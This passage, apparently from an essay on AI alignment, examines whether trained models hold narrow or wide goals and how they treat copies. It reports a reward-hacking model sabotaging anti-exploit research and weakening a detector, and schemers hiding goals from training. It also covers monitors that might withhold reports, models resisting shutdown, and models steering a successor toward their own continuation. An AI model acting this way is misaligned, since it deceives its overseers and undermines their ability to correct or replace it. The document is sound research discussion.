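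Information can even harm the second agent. Bostrom notes that the value of information is never negative in standard models, but that these models rely on idealisations, including the assumption that agents aren't transparent to one another. An evidential trader may want to become much better at predicting how distant agents reason, but still have reason to avoid learning what any particular agent decided, because that would break the correlation the trader relies on.

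### Cooperation with agents out of reach

Cooperation with unreachable agents differs from the other subgoals because a clip maker has no reason to pursue it under most combinations of goal and decision rule. Extending the trade between A and B shows what has to be true for it to be worthwhile:

n · w · k · (p − q) · G > L

Here L is what the agent gives up at home, and G is what each distant partner can produce for it. As before, n is the expected number of partners, w is the weight the goal gives to distant outcomes, k is the chance that a partner guesses the agent's goal correctly, and p − q is how much the agent's cooperation raises the chance that a partner cooperates. The agent must also use a decision rule that counts p − q as a reason to act, since the left-hand side is zero for a causal agent.

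The factors multiply, so several moderate doubts can combine into a strong one. Suppose the agent gives distant clips full weight, thinks there is an even chance that one partner exists and an even chance that the partner would guess right, and takes p − q to be 0.6. The product is 0.15, so the partner would have to produce nearly seven clips for each one the agent gives up, and B produced only three. A large n can make up for a low k or a weak correlation, but not for a zero elsewhere in the product.

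Distant cooperation is a convergent subgoal only for agents with the right combination of goals, beliefs and decision rule. Most of Bostrom's subgoals have fewer requirements.

An agent in that class might not look unusual. Oesterheld concludes that in practice people who accept his argument should promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection in their own surroundings. An observer couldn't easily tell whether an agent doing these things was trying to benefit its neighbours or strangers in another universe.

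In the table below, a dagger marks an inference that extends a published argument to a case or kind of goal its author doesn't discuss.

| Subgoal | Decision rule | Indexical single-world goal | Impersonal single-world goal | Impersonal all-worlds goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Causal | This instance must survive† | Some capable agent with the goal must survive | As for single-world, since distant copies can't help here† |
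| Goal preservation | Causal | Yes, unless the agent foresees copying | Usually, in enough capable agents† | Usually, but the agent could drop the distant part if clips add up† |
| Goal preservation | Evidential | As under the causal rule, if the only correlated agents are out of reach† | As under the causal rule, if the only correlated agents are out of reach† | The agent may act on a compromise goal or adopt it |
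| Resources, if clips add up | Causal | Yes, for this instance's use† | Yes, for whoever makes most clips† | As for single-world† |
| Resources, if returns diminish | Causal | Cautious about gambles† | Cautious about gambles† | Bolder about gambles if many clips exist elsewhere† |
| Resources, if one clip is enough | Causal | Enough to make one, and perhaps to keep checking† | Enough to make one, and perhaps to keep checking† | Perhaps none† |
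| Better reasoning and tools | Causal | Yes, if the improved agent still counts as this one† | Yes | Yes† |
| Better reasoning and tools | Evidential | As under the causal rule, if the only correlated agents are out of reach† | As under the causal rule, if the only correlated agents are out of reach† | Yes, but trade can change what is worth learning or building† |
| Cooperation with unreachable agents | Causal | No | No | No |
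| Cooperation with unreachable agents | Evidential | No | No | Yes, if n · w · k · (p − q) · G > L |

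## What is known about the scope of goals in trained AI systems

The goals of the three clip makers are stipulated, but developers don't write a final goal into a language model. They first train the model to predict text (pretraining), then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earned a high score. Any goals the model ends up with are by-products of this process and can't be looked up in its code. Anyone who wants to weight classes of goals by likelihood has to infer those likelihoods from how training works or how models behave.

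### Whether training favours indexical goals

Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, has disputed two arguments that training will produce indexical goals. Such a goal would be about a single run of the model, for example "that I score well on this task".

One argument starts from pretraining. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that to predict text well, a model has to learn personas, which are models of the agents that might be writing the text. Later training then leads the model to take on one of these personas. The people in human writing presumably want many things for themselves, so the model might too. Meinke replies that the same reasoning could favour goals about something "in the real world", since few people in books care only about the current conversation.

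Meinke cites an experiment in which a model learned to exploit flaws in its scoring and came to value reward highly. It then tried to sabotage research on preventing such exploits so that future instances of itself could easily get reward. He considers this mild evidence that the goal wasn't limited to the current run. The essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* describes a similar transcript, in which a model asked to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector reasoned about how to weaken it, even though nobody was going to use the detector on that episode. But researchers had built this model specifically to exhibit reward hacking, so the transcript provides little evidence about ordinary models.

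The other argument is that training several agents together forces their goals to be indexical. Suppose developers have a model do a task and then, in a separately scored episode, ask it to confess to any cheating. A model that cares about reward in both episodes may hide the cheating so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited, which lowers its confession score. A model that cares only about the current episode confesses and scores better. A model that cares only about its own score can also do better when several instances work on one codebase and each is scored on its own part, because helping another instance takes time away from that part.

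Meinke finds this plausible but thinks another kind of training pushes the other way. An agent with a long task may delegate work to sub-agents that run the same model, or continue from a summary of its work when the full record no longer fits in its context window. It does better if it identifies with those instances, which could give all of them a shared goal that isn't indexical. He expects that developers currently do much more of this kind of training than training in which agents compete.

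*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* agrees that interaction between episodes favours narrow goals but, contrary to the persona argument, suggests that pretraining could favour wider ones. Human writing usually refers to an AI system by its model name, as if there were only one of it, and developers try to give every instance the same character. A model that starts to seek reward might therefore seek it for everything that shares its weights. The essay still tentatively estimates that 55 per cent of reward-seekers would care only about the current episode. Another 25 per cent would have wider concerns and hide them to keep training from changing them, and 20 per cent would have wider concerns without hiding them. These estimates are guesses, not measurements, and apply only to systems that seek reward.

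Part of this dispute is about what counts as "I". "Reward for every instance with my weights" covers more than "reward for this run", but it is still indexical, since two models with different weights would want different instances to get the reward. Copies of one model would agree with each other, like the families of copies that care only about their own members. Neither goal is impersonal, as wanting paperclips no matter who makes them would be.

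Both kinds of reward-seeker want reward, so a small change in what a model regards as itself could also turn one kind into the other. The essay speculates that reflection would favour the wider kind, because an AI might come to see the line between episodes as arbitrary. Its narrow goal would then widen in a less calculated way than through the bargain an agent makes before it is copied.

### Motives that earn the same score

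A high score in training is compatible with goals of very different scope. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why, using what it calls the behavioural selection model. This model ranks motivations by how much influence over the AI's later behaviour they would gain through the actions they lead to. Three families do about equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want that influence itself, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
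- Schemers want something that the influence would help them get later.
- Some systems have a patchwork of other motives that happens to produce the right behaviour.

Suppose one system's goal is to get a high score on the current episode, another's is to be deployed, and a third's is for there to be as many paperclips as possible everywhere. All three have reason to do well in training, the third because it can't make many paperclips until developers deploy it. The first two goals are indexical and the third is impersonal, but developers can't tell from scores alone which system they have.

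One reason Redwood Research gives for expecting fitness-seekers rather than schemers is that a schemer has to keep track of why it is seeking a high score and when to stop, and this extra reasoning may weaken if training never uses it. This gives some support for expecting indexical goals, although Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog about keeping promises to early AI systems quotes a related prediction that many misaligned systems will have "clearly self-regarding preferences" or be quite unsure what they value on reflection.

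Among fitness-seekers, the scope can be even smaller than an episode. Reinforcement learning often strengthens each action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount rate. Suppose an episode has three actions, the only reward is 10 at the end, and γ is 1. Each action then has a return of 10, so a system whose only goal is a high return on its current action behaves exactly like one whose goal is a high reward over the whole episode. The two systems can behave differently if developers also score individual actions, for example by adding an overseer's approval to the return on each one.

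Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode is not the same as an instance. One running instance can pass through two episodes if developers score its confession separately from its work. Many instances can also belong to one episode if they all get the same score for a joint project. This weakens Meinke's argument from sub-agents. If the main agent and its helpers share a reward, they have reason to work together even if each cares only about "reward on my episode". Such training would extend each agent's goal across instances without making it impersonal.

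These motives can lead to different behaviour after training. Suppose developers use one instance of a model to monitor another. A monitor whose goal is reward on its own episode will probably report misconduct, because its score doesn't depend on how the other instance does. A monitor whose goal is for developers to keep using the model might not report it, since a report could lead them to withdraw the model.

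Redwood Research also discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system control of its own training in an isolated environment. A system that wants only current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers then won't deploy it. A system that wants to be deployed later should hold back. But the test works only if the system believes the offer, and developers who train against bad results may teach it to disbelieve such offers.

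### What models count as themselves

If training leaves the scope of "I" open, developers might be able to set it directly. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested this on five openly available models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B-it. They trained five versions of each model and taught each version a different account of what it is. One learned that it is its weights, for example, and another that it is the process currently running. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each version, filtered to remove any preferences, intentions or value judgments.

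They then gave the models multiple-choice scenarios, usually sampling each one 64 times. In one set, a maintainer proposed to end something about the model's deployment, such as its running process or every copy of its weights. Each version became more likely to reject the proposal that would end whatever it had learned to identify with. Rejection rose by 52 percentage points for the running instance, 45 for the weights, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Rejection of the other proposals fell more often than it rose.

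Further scenarios tested how the models treated copies. The figures are averages over the five models, in per cent.

| What "I" means | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system | Approves making a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
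| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

The versions that identified with their weights resisted losing every copy of them, but usually accepted shutdown if the same weights would run elsewhere. An agent with an impersonal goal might do the same. These versions, however, did so because they counted any copy of their weights as themselves, so accepting replacement by a copy doesn't show that a system's goal is impersonal.

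Some versions also tried to continue themselves in a successor that they were supposed to be building for an operator. In 96 per cent of answers, the models without extra training chose a successor that would follow the operator. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor their own continuation in 43 to 48 per cent of answers, although the dialogues contained no instruction to do this.

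Hao and Ho's experiment shows that a little training can change what a model says about itself and which options it then picks. It tells us much less about the goals of ordinary models. Models without the extra training gave answers that are hard to reconcile with one consistent self. They almost never said that a copy was "me", which may suggest that they identified with the instance, yet they accepted replacement by an unrelated system more often than replacement by a copy. They also approved a copy of themselves 15 per cent of the time, but essentially never approved a copy of an unrelated system.

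All of these choices were hypothetical. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. A self-concept also isn't a goal, since a model could regard every copy as itself without having any particular goal for those copies.

### Games against similar agents

Whether an agent cooperates with its copies depends as much on its decision rule as on its goal, and the evidence about decision rules is somewhat better. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors built a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found the same trend.

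Kundu and colleagues then tested how models play a prisoner's dilemma when told how similar the other player is to them. They gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0 per cent, always cooperated at 100, and began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but not at all at the highest scores.

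The models' written reasoning partly suggests why. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, which is the causal view. Others treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated expected payoffs from it. This interpretation doesn't specify what the other player does when it doesn't match. The models most often assumed that it would defect, but a few times that it would do the opposite of whatever they did.

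This assumption can make a large difference. In the earlier button dilemma, pressing right is better for an evidential agent if p − q is greater than 1/3. Let s be the similarity score. If a player that doesn't match always presses left, then p is s and q is 0, so the agent should press right when s is above 1/3. If a player that doesn't match does the opposite, then q is 1 − s and the threshold rises to 2/3. Two models with the same goal and decision rule could therefore act differently at a score of 50 per cent if they differ in this assumption.

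The models reasoned mostly about their own payoffs. They rarely appealed to the welfare of both players, but appealed to superrationality more often as the score rose, in up to 96 per cent of cases. This looks like an indexical goal combined with evidential reasoning. But the game gives each player its own points, so the models may just have understood that their task was to collect them. Kundu and colleagues also mention an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether the players expected to reason alike, not on whether they were the same model.

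Some results cast doubt on whether the models were reasoning this carefully about correlation. Three of them sometimes cooperated when they knew that a similarity score existed but hadn't seen it. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that represented only random noise. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities.

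It is also unclear whether further reinforcement learning would preserve the evidential pattern. Redwood Research notes that, in theory, such training selects for causal agents, which wouldn't return a favour once they had what they needed. But language models may have learned arguments for superrationality from human writing before this training affected them much.

### Cooperation that costs the helper something

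Instances of AI systems already cooperate outside such games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which instances of one model used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across evaluation runs. That doesn't show that they cared about one another, because instances with the same instructions or a shared impersonal goal will often work towards the same result. Selfish instances may also cooperate if each expects to gain.

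*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) comes closer to a useful test. In one of its studies, each model played a public goods game against three other instances of itself. Prompts told the instances to prioritise the common good, to prioritise their own payoff, or just to follow the rules. Players in this game contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, so a selfish evidential agent might contribute for the same reason that it presses the right button.

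In a better test, helping another agent would only lower an instance's score. Suppose developers ask the instance to make paperclips and score it only on the clips it makes itself. It can keep one unit of wire or send three units to another agent, which has no choice to make and can't send anything back. The developers give no instructions about helping and vary who receives the wire.

| What drives the instance | Recipient is a copy making clips | Recipient is a different model making clips | Recipient is a copy making staples |
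|---|---|---|---|
| Its own success | Keeps the wire | Keeps the wire | Keeps the wire |
| The success of any instance of its model | Sends it | Keeps it | Sends it |
| Paperclips, no matter who makes them | Sends it | Sends it | Keeps it |
| A general habit of helping | Sends it | Sends it | Sends it |

Since the recipient makes no choice, an evidential agent can't treat its own generosity as evidence that the recipient will be generous. An updateless agent is harder to classify because it may send wire to a copy even if it cares only about itself, just as it would pay in the earlier copying example.

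The reward also has to be real, since points in a prompt may mean nothing to the model. Running the test during reinforcement learning would solve that problem, but it would also teach the model to keep the wire. The model's earliest choices would therefore be the most informative. A model with a wide goal might also keep the wire to prevent training from changing that goal, so sending the wire would be stronger evidence of a wide goal than keeping it would be of a narrow one.

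*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic about such tests. It argues that neither observing a system's behaviour nor looking for goals in its internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively, because both methods depend on prior assumptions about agents and goals. The wire test also depends on assumptions, including that the instance has something like one of the four motives in the table. It could still give observers most of what they need by showing that some descriptions of a system predict its behaviour better than others.

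None of these experiments tests whether a system cares about worlds it can't reach. In Kundu and colleagues' games, the other player's choice affects the model's own payoff, and Hao and Ho's scenarios involve copies and successors that a maintainer could run. Even the wire test wouldn't reveal such concern, because an instance that wants clips anywhere in its own universe and one that wants clips in every universe would send the wire to the same recipients.
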